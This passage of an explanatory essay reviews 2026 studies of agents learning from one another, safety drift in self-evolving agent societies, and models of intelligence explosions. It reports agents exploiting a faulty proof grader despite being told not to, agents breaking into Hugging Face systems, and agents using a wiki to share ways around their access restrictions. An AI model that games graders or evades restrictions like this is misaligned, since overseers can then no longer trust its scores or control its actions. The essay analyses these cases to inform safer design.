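*SAGE* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when each agent is responsible for its own performance and must decide for itself how to use what it reads about the others. The five agents were built on DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. In the social condition, all five could read one another's histories. In the solitary condition, an agent saw only its own history but got as many attempts per round as the whole group combined. This prevents the group from winning just by making more attempts, but it does not equalise the computation used for reading.

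On a machine-learning research task, one of three kinds of work the agents took on, reading other agents' histories made no clear difference to any of them. This is weak evidence, because the test used a single task from a larger benchmark and two of the competing models also served as judges. Each group member had also made only a fifth as many attempts as its solitary counterpart. The histories may have made up for the missing practice, or the extra practice may have helped very little, and the comparison cannot show which.

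In DrugWars, a trading game about buying low, selling high and paying off a debt, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 did better with access to the group's histories than with extra practice alone, but Kimi did worse. The group's histories did the most harm to the agent with the best solitary record. This fits the idea that peers help an agent whose own search is narrow but distract one that already has a good strategy.

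The third activity was Splendor, a competitive board game about collecting gems. DeepSeek became good at beating Doubao. The researchers then secretly had other models play under Doubao's name, leaving its public history unchanged, and DeepSeek's advantage shrank. DeepSeek had apparently learned how to beat Doubao in particular. This is learning from a peer, but it would not make an agent more capable in general.

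*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) describes an experiment closer to agents swapping skills. Each population had five agents with the same base model and initial skill file. The agents answered questions while obeying several constraints that software could check. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a skill, test one on 100 practice questions or leave its skills alone. Agents in the social populations could also copy the skill a peer had just used and see that skill's practice score. Every agent earned rewards only for its own answers.

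The researchers counted every token that any agent spent on learning, including the search behind each copied skill. If J(C) is the average performance of a population's skills after it has spent C tokens, the social advantage is

ΔJ(C) = J_social(C) − J_solo(C).

A positive value means that the exchange itself helped, because both populations have the same number of agents and have spent the same amount. Jha and colleagues call the result "recursive social improvement" only if this value is positive and agents also revise skills that others have already revised. They tested accuracy on 200 new questions, with six populations in each condition:

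| Model | Advantage at equal cost, in points | Average advantage during learning, in points | Rounds spent copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.14 ± 0.35 | 0.19 ± 0.59 | 36% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.98 ± 0.85 | 1.31 ± 0.61 | 8% |

The ± figures are standard errors, so neither advantage at equal cost is distinguishable from zero. With copying, GLM's social populations found good skills sooner, but the solitary ones had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's social populations also used about a third fewer learning tokens to reach similar accuracy. Part of that saving is automatic, because a copied skill already has a score, while a newly revised one must be tested on 100 practice questions.

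The agents did build on one another's work. By the final round, 83% of the skills in use in the GPT-OSS populations and 57% in the GLM populations had at least once been revised by one agent, copied by another and then revised again. So agents can build on one another's improvements without becoming more capable than they would have been alone.

### Why didn't copying help more?

Jha and colleagues looked for the reason in a simpler setting, a row of 25 slot machines with different average payouts. Ten agents played for 100 rounds, and before each play an agent could look at which machine a peer had last chosen and what it had paid. A short hand-written algorithm earned about 26 more units of reward over the game with this information than when playing alone. None of three small language models showed a clear advantage at equal cost, and all three earned 30% to 52% less per token when they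 could watch their peers. Only the largest of these drops, for GPT-OSS-20B, was statistically reliable.

The models chose well when they copied. In 93% of comparable plays, the machine GPT-OSS-20B copied was better than the best one the agent had found for itself. But the agents then settled on the machines they had copied and stopped trying others. Jha and colleagues connect this to a problem Rogers described in 1988 in the study of cultural evolution. Copying helps the individual, but if everyone does it, nobody finds anything new to copy.

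The agents built on Qwen3-14B sometimes deliberated for so long about whether to watch a peer, and which one, that they ran out of tokens before playing. They completed a play in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% when alone.

The researchers tried to repair both faults. Reserving half of each agent's tokens for playing solved the second, and forcing agents to search independently in 15% of their turns made the GPT-OSS-20B agents try more machines. But neither change made social populations reliably better than solitary ones given the same treatment. The agents were still poor at weighing what they had seen against what they had found for themselves.

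The same narrowing occurred in the experiment with skill files. The final skills of five solitary GPT-OSS agents came from almost five separate starting revisions, while those of five social agents usually all came from one. For GLM, the number of separate origins fell from five among solitary agents to about 2.3 among social ones. An early discovery spread through the social agents before any of them had explored the alternatives.

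Better timing may help with this. Jha and colleagues gave each agent exactly four chances to copy, either all within the first ten rounds or spread across the whole run. With the spread-out schedule, GLM's populations finished 2.4 points higher than with the early one and 3 points higher than solitary agents, although the comparison with solitary agents used final scores, not scores at equal cost. Early copying probably helps less because many peers are still using the original file, and there is nothing to learn from it.

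Simple rules also handled copying better than the models did. In some populations, a program chose at random each round whether an agent would revise its own skill or copy a peer's. These populations used about a quarter as many learning tokens as a full solitary search and finished with almost the same accuracy. With equal token use, random copying gave GLM an advantage of about 1.6 points. This is the best evidence of a social advantage in these experiments, but it is one of many comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

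The form of the information matters as well. Pan and colleagues varied what the agents could see about the previous rounds of DrugWars:

| What agents saw | Average score | Agents that beat their own score with no history |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | – |
| A written summary of the last round | 33 | 4 of 5 |
| Every agent's full history | 39 | 3 of 5 |
| Rankings and scores only | 43 | 4 of 5 |
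| The last winner's full record | 55 | 4 of 5 |

Scores varied widely between agents. Gemini scored 127 with the winner's record, far above any other agent, and without Gemini the winner's record does no better than the rankings. DeepSeek scored lower with full histories than with none, even though it was one of the two agents that gained from them in the main experiment. The exact order of the options is therefore uncertain. But giving agents everything to read was clearly not the best choice, and choosing what to show them helped with a task they did poorly on their own.

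### Could a large network gain ability as a whole?

Humans became far more capable over the last ten thousand years with much the same brains, largely by learning from one another. Agents seem better suited to this than people are. They can copy a skill exactly in a few seconds, whereas a person may need years to learn a trade. Millions of agents could work on different problems at once and publish what they find. Each useful skill would then help other agents discover more, and the network could keep gaining ability while each base model stayed the same.

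Chen, Guan and colleagues open their paper with a version of this argument, suggesting that the technological singularity is already unfolding, "not as a single rupture but as a distributed, incremental process", as agents modify themselves and share what they learn. Their data give this little support, since most posts on the site were soon getting no response.

Jha and colleagues mention a project that better supports the optimists, in which OpenAI coordinated roughly 10,000 agents on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Large groups of agents can evidently work together on something difficult. However, those agents had a common goal and someone to coordinate them, while the argument about networks depends on useful cooperation arising among agents that belong to different people and do different jobs.

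The experiments support some parts of the argument. Agents discover things that others can use, and they revise what they copy. In the coding experiments, agents with the same model still invented different tools. The argument is weakest where it assumes that more agents will discover more. If five agents all quickly copy one early success, the group searches little more widely than a single agent would. A million agents might avoid this because they start out more varied, or they might spread the first popular skill faster. We can't tell which would happen from experiments on groups of two, five or ten agents.

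These experiments were unfair to social learning in one respect. All the agents in Jha's skill populations practised on the same 100 questions, so a peer never had experience that an agent could not have gained by itself. Deployed agents have much more varied experience. The travel assistant may never have booked a Norwegian ferry, while another agent books one every week. Copying that agent's skill would give the assistant facts it could not work out by thinking about train tickets. A test with different tasks for each agent might well find a larger benefit, particularly for this kind of practical knowledge. The models were also fairly small, and a stronger one might make better decisions about when to copy.

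In another respect, the experiments favored sharing, because every copied skill came with a reliable practice score from the same kind of task. A reader on Moltbook gets upvotes, which may come from people or from one operator with several accounts. Networks that attached real test results to each skill would be closer to the conditions in which sharing has worked.

Even a well-designed network might gain less than the argument suggests. If copying cuts the cost of learning by three quarters, the agents can do four times as much searching for the same money, but this big improvement happens only once. For the gains to compound, the agents would have to spend the savings on new search, and the skills they found would have to make the next round of search cheaper again. The GPT-OSS agents in Jha's experiment instead made fewer revisions of their own and finished no more accurate than the agents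 that had worked alone.

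## What spreads when agents copy one another?

When agents copy one another, they tend to spread whatever earns a good score. A useful method can reach many agents quickly this way, but so can a method that exploits a flaw in the evaluator, and scores go up in both cases.

In the skill-file experiments, every copied skill came with a reliable practice score. A Google DeepMind study from September 2026 shows what can happen when agents share their work freely and the scores become unreliable.

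### A hundred agents and a faulty grader

According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* on 3 September. The researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents, all running the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Clark writes in *Import AI 472* that the problems ranged from simple ones to unsolved conjectures. The researchers told every agent not to cheat and warned that any attempt to get around the checks would earn no credit.

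The agents could post on a public board, send one another direct messages and browse a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the software added it to the library and permanently closed the problem, so only the first agent to submit an accepted proof got the credit.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the grader that let it claim a problem without proving anything. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used the flaw to claim the other 34.

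The agents edited their own scaffolds in ways that raised their scores but made them no better at mathematics. Prover-theta saved its discovery in memory as a breakthrough for future runs, and other agents wrote the method into their own reference files. The agents' recorded rate rose from about 0.65 problems a minute to about 1.26, on problems that none of them had managed to solve in the first hour. Someone watching only the scores would have seen research speed up, much as we might expect at the start of an intelligence explosion.

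The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Thirty-eight agents noticed the cheating, and nearly two thirds of them objected. Some of the converts also reported the flaw and suggested ways to fix it, so the groups are not fully distinct.

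The converts changed their minds partly because the library showed them that the method worked and that nobody had punished the agents using it. One agent concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) explains that such agents began to treat the automatic checks, rather than their written instructions, as the real rules.

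Competition also pushed the agents to cheat. An honest agent could spend a long time on a genuine proof and then lose the problem to a peer that had done a fraction of the work. As problems disappeared, one agent wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" The agents in this experiment were under pressure both to imitate their peers and to compete with them, so we can't tell whether they would have copied the exploit without a race. In July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one reasoned that this was outside its task but that its peers were doing it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

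### Why the objections had no effect

The whistleblowers understood the flaw well. After losing a difficult problem, prover-beta examined the library, worked out what had happened, warned three peers and filed bug reports. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw without using it to claim a problem, and posted a public warning. Others asked the organisers to cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems.

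Agents reported the cheating to a feedback channel that nobody was monitoring. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers read the complaints only after the run. Anyone monitoring the channel would still have had less than half an hour to act. The agents themselves could not remove a false proof, block another agent, reopen a problem or impose a penalty. Prover-beta stopped working in protest and prover-rho left the simulation, which may have reduced competition for the agents that cheated.

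DeepMind's researchers think repairing the grader would not be enough, because agents looking for the next flaw would have the advantage of speed and persistence. They draw on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. In her terms the library is a commons, and its users need rules they can help make and penalties that start small and grow for repeat offenders.

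This would have given the whistleblowers some power, but cheats could also use it to get honest proofs removed. The objectors outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14, but another group of agents might split the other way. Penalising the right agents requires knowing which proofs are genuine, so better rules for the group still depend on a good evaluator, although they could alert it sooner.

The researchers also advise against cutting off communication between agents, because the library that spread the exploit also let the whistleblowers see the false proofs. Agents without a permitted channel may also create their own. Clark reports that in mid-June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions.

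### How far does one case go?

This is a case study of a few runs. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred across independent runs but doesn't say how many, and the published percentages describe one group of agents. We shouldn't treat 14% as the general rate at which agents cheat. The 100 agents used the same model and influenced one another, so they provide much less evidence than 100 separate trials would. If prover-theta had found the flaw when only two problems were left, far fewer agents would have had a chance to use it.

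The size of the group may also matter. Quadir, of City St George's, University of London, describes research in which groups of agents with the same model and the same task reached opposite outcomes because one group was larger. Some agents in the DeepMind study may have behaved differently because they suspected they were being tested. One guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to see whether agents would cheat.

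Most deployed agents aren't racing to claim problems, but bad methods can still spread among them, even without any intention to cheat. Suppose the travel assistant writes a skill for refunds that marks a request as complete once it has sent the form. Another agent's skill waits for the money to arrive, so it reports fewer completed refunds. Other agents compare the two skills and install the first because its reported success rate is higher. Their owners then see more refunds marked as complete but don't receive any more money.

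### An argument that isolated agents cannot stay safe

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (February 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues argue that a society of agents left to itself will always become less safe. They claim that no society of agents can be continuously self-evolving, completely isolated and lastingly safe all at once.

The paper models the human safety standard as a probability distribution π, which gives how often an ideally safe system would produce each possible piece of text. The state of all the agents in round t, written Θₜ, consists of their weights. In each round the agents generate text, may filter it by their own criteria, and then retrain on what is left.

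The society is isolated if

P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, π) = P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ).

This means that once we know the agents' current state, also knowing the safety standard would not help us predict their next state. The standard may have shaped the agents during their original training, but nothing corrects them afterwards. The condition would fail if a person removed unsafe text before each round of training, because the next state would then also depend on that person's judgement.

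From this condition Wang and colleagues derive the inequality

I(π; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π; Θₜ).

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one thing by observing another. The inequality means that the agents' next state can't contain more information about the safety standard than their current state does. This is an instance of a standard theorem called the data processing inequality. Similarly, when people pass a message down a line and the third person hears only from the second, the third can't know more about the original message than the second did.

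Wang and colleagues add an argument about rare behaviour, because the inequality alone does not show that anything gets lost. If a kind of output has probability p, the chance that it is missing from a training set of N outputs is (1 − p)ᴺ. For example, if one output in 10,000 shows an agent declining to pass on its owner's medical records, a training set of 10,000 outputs will contain no such example about 37% of the time, and a set of 1,000 will contain none about 90% of the time. When the examples are missing, retraining does nothing directly to preserve the behaviour. Wang and colleagues assume that without nearby examples the behaviour becomes less likely on average, which makes it even more likely to be missing from the next training set.

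They also ran agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 20 rounds in two systems. In one, an agent wrote questions, another answered them, and both updated their weights. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers gave the agents 50 harmful requests, using a known method of getting models to comply, and asked them 817 questions designed to test whether models repeat common falsehoods.

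In the system that updated its weights, the average harmfulness of answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The attack also succeeded more often, and the agents became less truthful. The system with memory lost its resistance to harmful requests more slowly, but its truthfulness declined faster, perhaps because agents put one another's mistakes into the summaries.

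These results are consistent with the argument, but they are a weak test of it. The agents that updated their weights started with a harmfulness score of 3.6 out of 5, so their decline doesn't show that a safe system would become unsafe. More importantly, the experiment did not include the same systems with outside correction, so we can't tell whether isolation caused the decline or whether this kind of training would have caused it anyway.

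### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality implies that information about the standard cannot rise, but it can stay constant forever if the agents change only in ways that preserve everything they know about safety. The conclusion that it falls depends on the argument about rare behaviour, which in turn depends on how the agents train and on the assumption about missing examples. Wang and colleagues put "always vanishing" in their paper's full title, but their formal result describes a "typical outcome" and applies only to systems whose outputs are already so concentrated that some safe behaviour is very rare.

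The definition of the standard causes another problem. Mutual information can be positive only if both variables are uncertain, but Wang and colleagues define the standard, π, as one fixed target. Observing the agents can't reduce uncertainty about π because there is none, so the mutual information is zero in every round and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0.

We can repair this by treating the standard as a random variable. Suppose people were equally likely to want agents to ask before sharing a passport number with a hotel or to share it without asking, and the agents learned in training which one people wanted. The agents' state then carries one bit of information about the standard, which they could lose over time. This seems a reasonable way to read the theorem, but an agent can have information about a rule without obeying it. An agent that deliberately broke every rule would reveal as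 much about the rules as one that followed them all.

Agents can even become safer without new information. Suppose that 90% of their outputs are safe, and that they can recognise and discard 80% of the unsafe ones before retraining. About 98% of the remaining text is safe, so retraining on it should improve their behaviour. Wang and colleagues' model allows such a filter, as long as it depends only on what the agents already know. The improvement might not last, since retraining could also damage the agents' ability to recognise unsafe text. Still, the example shows that the inequality alone does not make a decline inevitable.

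Most deployed agents also don't fit the model, because their weights stay fixed. If W is the weights and Fₜ is the agents' files in round t, their full state is the two together. Even in complete isolation,

I(π; W) ≤ I(π; W, Fₜ) ≤ I(π; W, F₀).

An OpenClaw agent that only edits its notes may lose information about the standard from its files, but it always keeps what its weights contain. It is therefore not at risk of forgetting through repeated retraining.

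Such agents also get outside input. Owners correct them, web pages give them facts, and airlines reject their bookings. Wang and colleagues treat Moltbook as a closed society, although people prompt many of its agents and sometimes post in their place. Some of their examples can also be read differently. They present the lobster religion as a shared hallucination, but it could just as well have been role-play. In a case they call a collusion attack, an agent published a secret key. Those who replied joined in the joke but also gave good advice, warning others not to use the key and recommending that it be replaced.

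Outside contact can correct an agent's errors, but a stranger's post can also make an agent worse. The theorem covers a society with no outside contact, so it does not describe Moltbook, where agents hear from many people, including some who want to steal from them.

### Agents can become less safe with the same weights

A deployed agent can therefore keep all the safety training in its weights and still behave worse, because its notes now counteract that training. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models. The agents did harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated home and saved lessons from them. They then received harmful instructions, with the most relevant lessons included in the prompt.

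All seven became more likely to carry out the harmful instructions on all three benchmarks. On one web benchmark, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a second experiment, where agents kept adding lessons as they worked, GPT-4o's rate on that benchmark rose to 51%. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the lessons seem to have caused most of the increase.

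This is probably because lessons from successful tasks cover how to get things done but rarely when to refuse, since harmless tasks don't call for refusal. Adding memories of refusals reduced the problem but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

Some of the increase in unsafe behavior came from a gain in ability. In 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases in the simulated home, depending on the model, the lessons mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly. Before that, the agent had failed to do harm because it was bad at the task.

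An unsafe habit can also begin with a sensible correction. Suppose a hotel complains that the travel assistant left out some details, and the assistant writes a rule to include everything relevant in every message. The next month, it sends a tour company the owner's passport number. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used 48 sequences of tasks to look for such failures in personal assistants that could edit their instructions, memory or skills. Allowing these edits helped the agents complete more tasks in all but one comparison, but led to safety failures in every comparison.

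The matching agents that could not edit themselves stayed safe, largely because Das and colleagues kept only safety tests that the unedited agent had passed. They then revised those tests to find ones that the edited agent would fail. Their results show that such failures exist with recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but not how common they are.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that a particular incident in an agent's memory could trigger unsafe behaviour abruptly, whereas the forgetting in the isolation argument is slow. This could make copied skills more dangerous, since a single bad one might be enough to make an agent unsafe. The experiments followed agents learning from their own experience, so they don't measure how often unsafe habits pass from one agent to another.

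### What would a trustworthy evaluator change?

An evaluator can supply information that the agents don't have. When an airline refuses a boarding pass, for example, the assistant learns something it couldn't have learned by talking with its peers. The agents' next state now depends on the outside world, so the inequality in the isolation argument no longer limits what they can learn.

Agreement within a group is not a reliable sign that an answer is correct. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, a later paper by an overlapping team, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a system that writes its own maths questions and trains on its own answers. The system answers each question several times and treats the most common answer as correct. If it makes the same mistake in six of ten attempts, training rewards the mistake. Its accuracy on separate questions with known answers peaked in round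 4 of 15 and later declined. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to a lack of anything new to learn, but training would also have rewarded any mistake the system made consistently.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* proposes placing an outside verifier between the agents' discussions and their updates. The verifier could apply fixed rules, which are fast and use few resources but miss unfamiliar problems, or rely on human reviewers, who catch subtler problems but take much longer. Wang's team also suggests periodically comparing the agents with an earlier safe version and restoring that version if they have drifted too far.

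But the DeepMind grader was also outside the agents, and it failed. An evaluator has to withstand agents searching for high scores, and sharing makes this harder. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing a flaw in the grader. An agent that makes ten attempts alone has about a 1% chance of finding it. If 100 agents make ten attempts each, there is about a 63% chance that at least one finds it, and if they share what works, all of them can soon use it, just as they could a useful skill.

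A grader's average accuracy can therefore be misleading. It might accept only one in a hundred ordinary bad proofs but every bad proof that uses a particular trick. Once agents learn the trick, nearly all the bad proofs they submit will use it, and the grader will accept them.

One remedy is to check accepted work a second time, in a different way, before sharing it. If DeepMind's library had held each proof for an hour while someone rechecked it, agents could not have learned the exploit there within 27 minutes, though they could still have described it in direct messages. Honest agents would also have had to wait an hour to learn from one another's proofs in the library. The people running such a library would need a way to withdraw a bad entry and tell every agent that had copied it.

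A better evaluator could make peer output much more useful. In the earlier example of an agent judging posts, only about 17% of the advice it accepted was useful. If it judged 99% of posts correctly instead of 80%, the figure would be about 84%. Software tests and proof checkers can sometimes come close to that accuracy, if they check the right thing. When no such test exists, as when agents try to make emails friendlier, they would mostly copy one another's taste.

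## When does a self-improvement loop speed up, and when does it run down?

Suppose the evaluator works, so that every gain an agent records is real. Each improvement makes the system better at finding further improvements, but it also uses up one of the easier ones. The loop speeds up if the system improves faster than the search gets harder, and runs down otherwise. Finding the right numbers is much harder than the mathematics, which is mostly school algebra.

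### One gain leads to another

Suppose a gain of size 1 helps a system find a further gain of size g. That one helps it find a gain of size g², and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

With g = 0.5 the total is 2, so the feedback doubles the first gain and then stops. The first five gains already add up to 1.94. The gains also halve each time in Chalmers's failing path, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%.

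With g = 0.9 the total is 10, and with g = 0.95 it is 20. A loop can therefore multiply people's efforts many times without sustaining itself, and when g is close to 1, small changes in it greatly change the total. At g = 1, each gain produces another of the same size, so the total grows for as long as the process runs. Above 1, each gain is larger than the one before.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the feedback into links. Better algorithms make a model more capable, and a more capable model helps researchers find better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the two elasticities, so it is zero if either of them is zero. If algorithms that are 1% better make the model 0.5% more capable, and a model that is 1% more capable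 speeds up the search for new algorithms by 0.8%, the strength of the loop is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Existing algorithms can also directly help the search, for example by giving researchers something to build on, or hinder it. If this effect adds 0.3, the total is 0.7. Progress accelerates by itself only when the total exceeds 1, because then algorithms that are 1% better raise the rate of new improvement by more than 1%.

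*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a "reproduction number" as the boost that a gain gives to later research, divided by how much harder the gain makes further progress. If a 1% advance makes research 0.8% more productive but the next advance 1% harder, the number is 0.8 and the effect dies away. Doubling the number of human researchers speeds up progress but leaves this ratio unchanged, so fast progress is not evidence that a loop has passed the threshold of 1.

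### When the software does the research

The sum follows the consequences of one gain, but we need a growth equation to follow the level of the software over time. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) introduces such an equation with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers.

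- If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the next one needs 6 papers, which two researchers write in 3 months. The one after that needs 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress keeps slowing down.
- If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the next one needs 3, which two researchers write in 1.5 months. Four researchers then finish the following one in a little over a month. Progress keeps speeding up, and in the model infinitely many doublings fit into the first eight months.

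Research gets harder in both cases. The break-even point is a factor of two, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

To write this as an equation, let A be the level of the software, measured by how much research the AI systems can do in a month on a fixed stock of computers. Let K be cumulative research effort, meaning all the research work that anyone has done so far. The returns to research effort, r, is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of K. In units where both start at 1,

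A = K^r.

If r = 0.5, for example, it takes four times as much cumulative effort to double the level of the software. Once AI supplies all the effort, K grows at the rate A:

dK/dt = A = K^r.

We can now work out how long each doubling of A takes. To double A, K must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling starts from a K that is larger by that factor, so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort. But the AI systems now work twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes

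2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before.

For r = 0.7 this comes to 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. If the first takes 30 days, the next four take 40, 54, 73 and 98 days. For r = 1.2 it comes to 0.891, and the sequence is 30, 27, 24, 21 and 19 days. These times shrink by a constant factor, so we can add them up with the same formula as before. In the model, the total time for infinitely many doublings is 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.2, times the length of the first, which is about 275 days.

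| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes 30 days | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 84 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.4 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 300 days | Never |
| 1.2 | 89% as long | 188 days | 275 days |
| 3 | 63% as long | 80 days | 81 days |

So r = 1 is the event horizon in its third sense, the threshold of self-sustaining growth. Growth doesn't change suddenly at that point. At r = 0.7 the software goes on improving forever, because the AI systems never stop working, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the first year it would improve about thirtyfold, which Eth and Davidson think is very roughly as fast as the best AI systems were already improving in 2025 with help from better and more numerous chips. A loop below the threshold could therefore seem very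 fast to people living through it. A loop above the threshold could also be slow, since if r = 1.2 and the first doubling takes two years, the model doesn't reach its infinite point for 18 years.

### Why the infinity is not a forecast

With r = 1.2, the fiftieth doubling would take two and a half hours and leave the software about a quadrillion times better than it started. Something would stop the process before then. Eth and Davidson point out that signals take time to cross a chip and that a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. As software approaches such limits, r must fall. Nobody knows how far away they are, and Davidson and Houlden treat that distance as a separate quantity in their model of how large an explosion could get.

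A company also has to improve its models in discrete steps, because it must design, train, test and deploy each model before that model can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If the generation time never falls below a month, there can be at most twelve generations in a year. Each adds a finite amount of improvement, so the year's total is finite however large the steps are.

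The loop could reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per trip shrank towards zero fast enough. If the first trip takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. If the trips instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

This rules out a literal infinity but still allows extremely fast growth. If each trip takes a full year and adds the square of the current level, a system that starts at 2 goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million in four years.

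The delay matters much more when the feedback is only slightly above the threshold. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.2, an extra gain grows by at most 20% per development cycle, no matter how many researchers are working. Doubling takes nearly four cycles, or almost two years if each cycle lasts six months.

### An equation from economics

The growth equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe technology in general:

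dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β).

Here A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ (delta) is the researchers' basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and less than 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

With a fixed number of researchers, A's percentage growth falls as A rises. Steady growth therefore requires more and more researchers, who in Jones's account came from a growing population. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research inside the model produces technology, but the long-run pace depends on population growth, which is set outside the model.

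AI would remove the dependence on population. If C is the computing power that runs AI researchers, and A is how efficiently they use it, then L = C × A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

Growth now accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, even when C never changes. The worked example above assumed no duplication (λ = 1). Duplication brings every case closer to steady growth. If λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 16% longer than the last when r = 0.7, compared with 35% longer without duplication. When r = 1.2, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last, compared with 89%.

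### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r using data from the past, when people did nearly all the work. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

Tadepalli (2026) calculates r for recent AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, which is 1.33 doublings of efficiency. The staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an r of 1.07.

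He also collects earlier estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues used decades of data on chess programs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision (software that recognises images).

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Not given | 1–4 | Several areas of software |
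| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Tadepalli (2026) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mostly the cost of running language models |

Only the estimate from language models has a range entirely above 1. At a central value of 0.83, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, while at 1.89 each takes 28% less time.

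Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. One of Tadepalli's sources found that the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on hard science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, excluding the effect of better hardware. That figure alone would give an r of about 1.4. Another source, based on retraining older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, traced a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but almost all of it came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Changes that help regardless of scale contributed only about 2.6-fold, which alone would give an r of about 0.1.

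These figures matter because the equation holds computing power fixed. If past innovations helped mainly because companies kept building larger models, AI researchers working on a fixed stock of computers could not expect the same gains.

Counting staff also probably makes r look too high. Companies gave their researchers far more computing power for experiments over the same period, and some of the progress came from that. Tadepalli's model leaves it out, as he acknowledges. His staff figures also start in late 2022, while his prices start in April 2024.

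To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran his model 200,000 times with inputs from plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The share of runs with an explosion was 0% in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and 85% in the fastest fifth. We would learn more from better data on the rate of efficiency progress than from better data on all his other inputs together.

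Calculations based on how much AI currently helps researchers give less support to the idea of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively find feedback of about 9%, below the 15% their model requires. In a sceptical essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer computers?

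AI research requires computing power for experiments as well as labour, but so far we have considered only labour. If the number of machines stayed the same, a thousand times as many researchers might just wait longer to run their experiments. This limit on progress is called the compute bottleneck.

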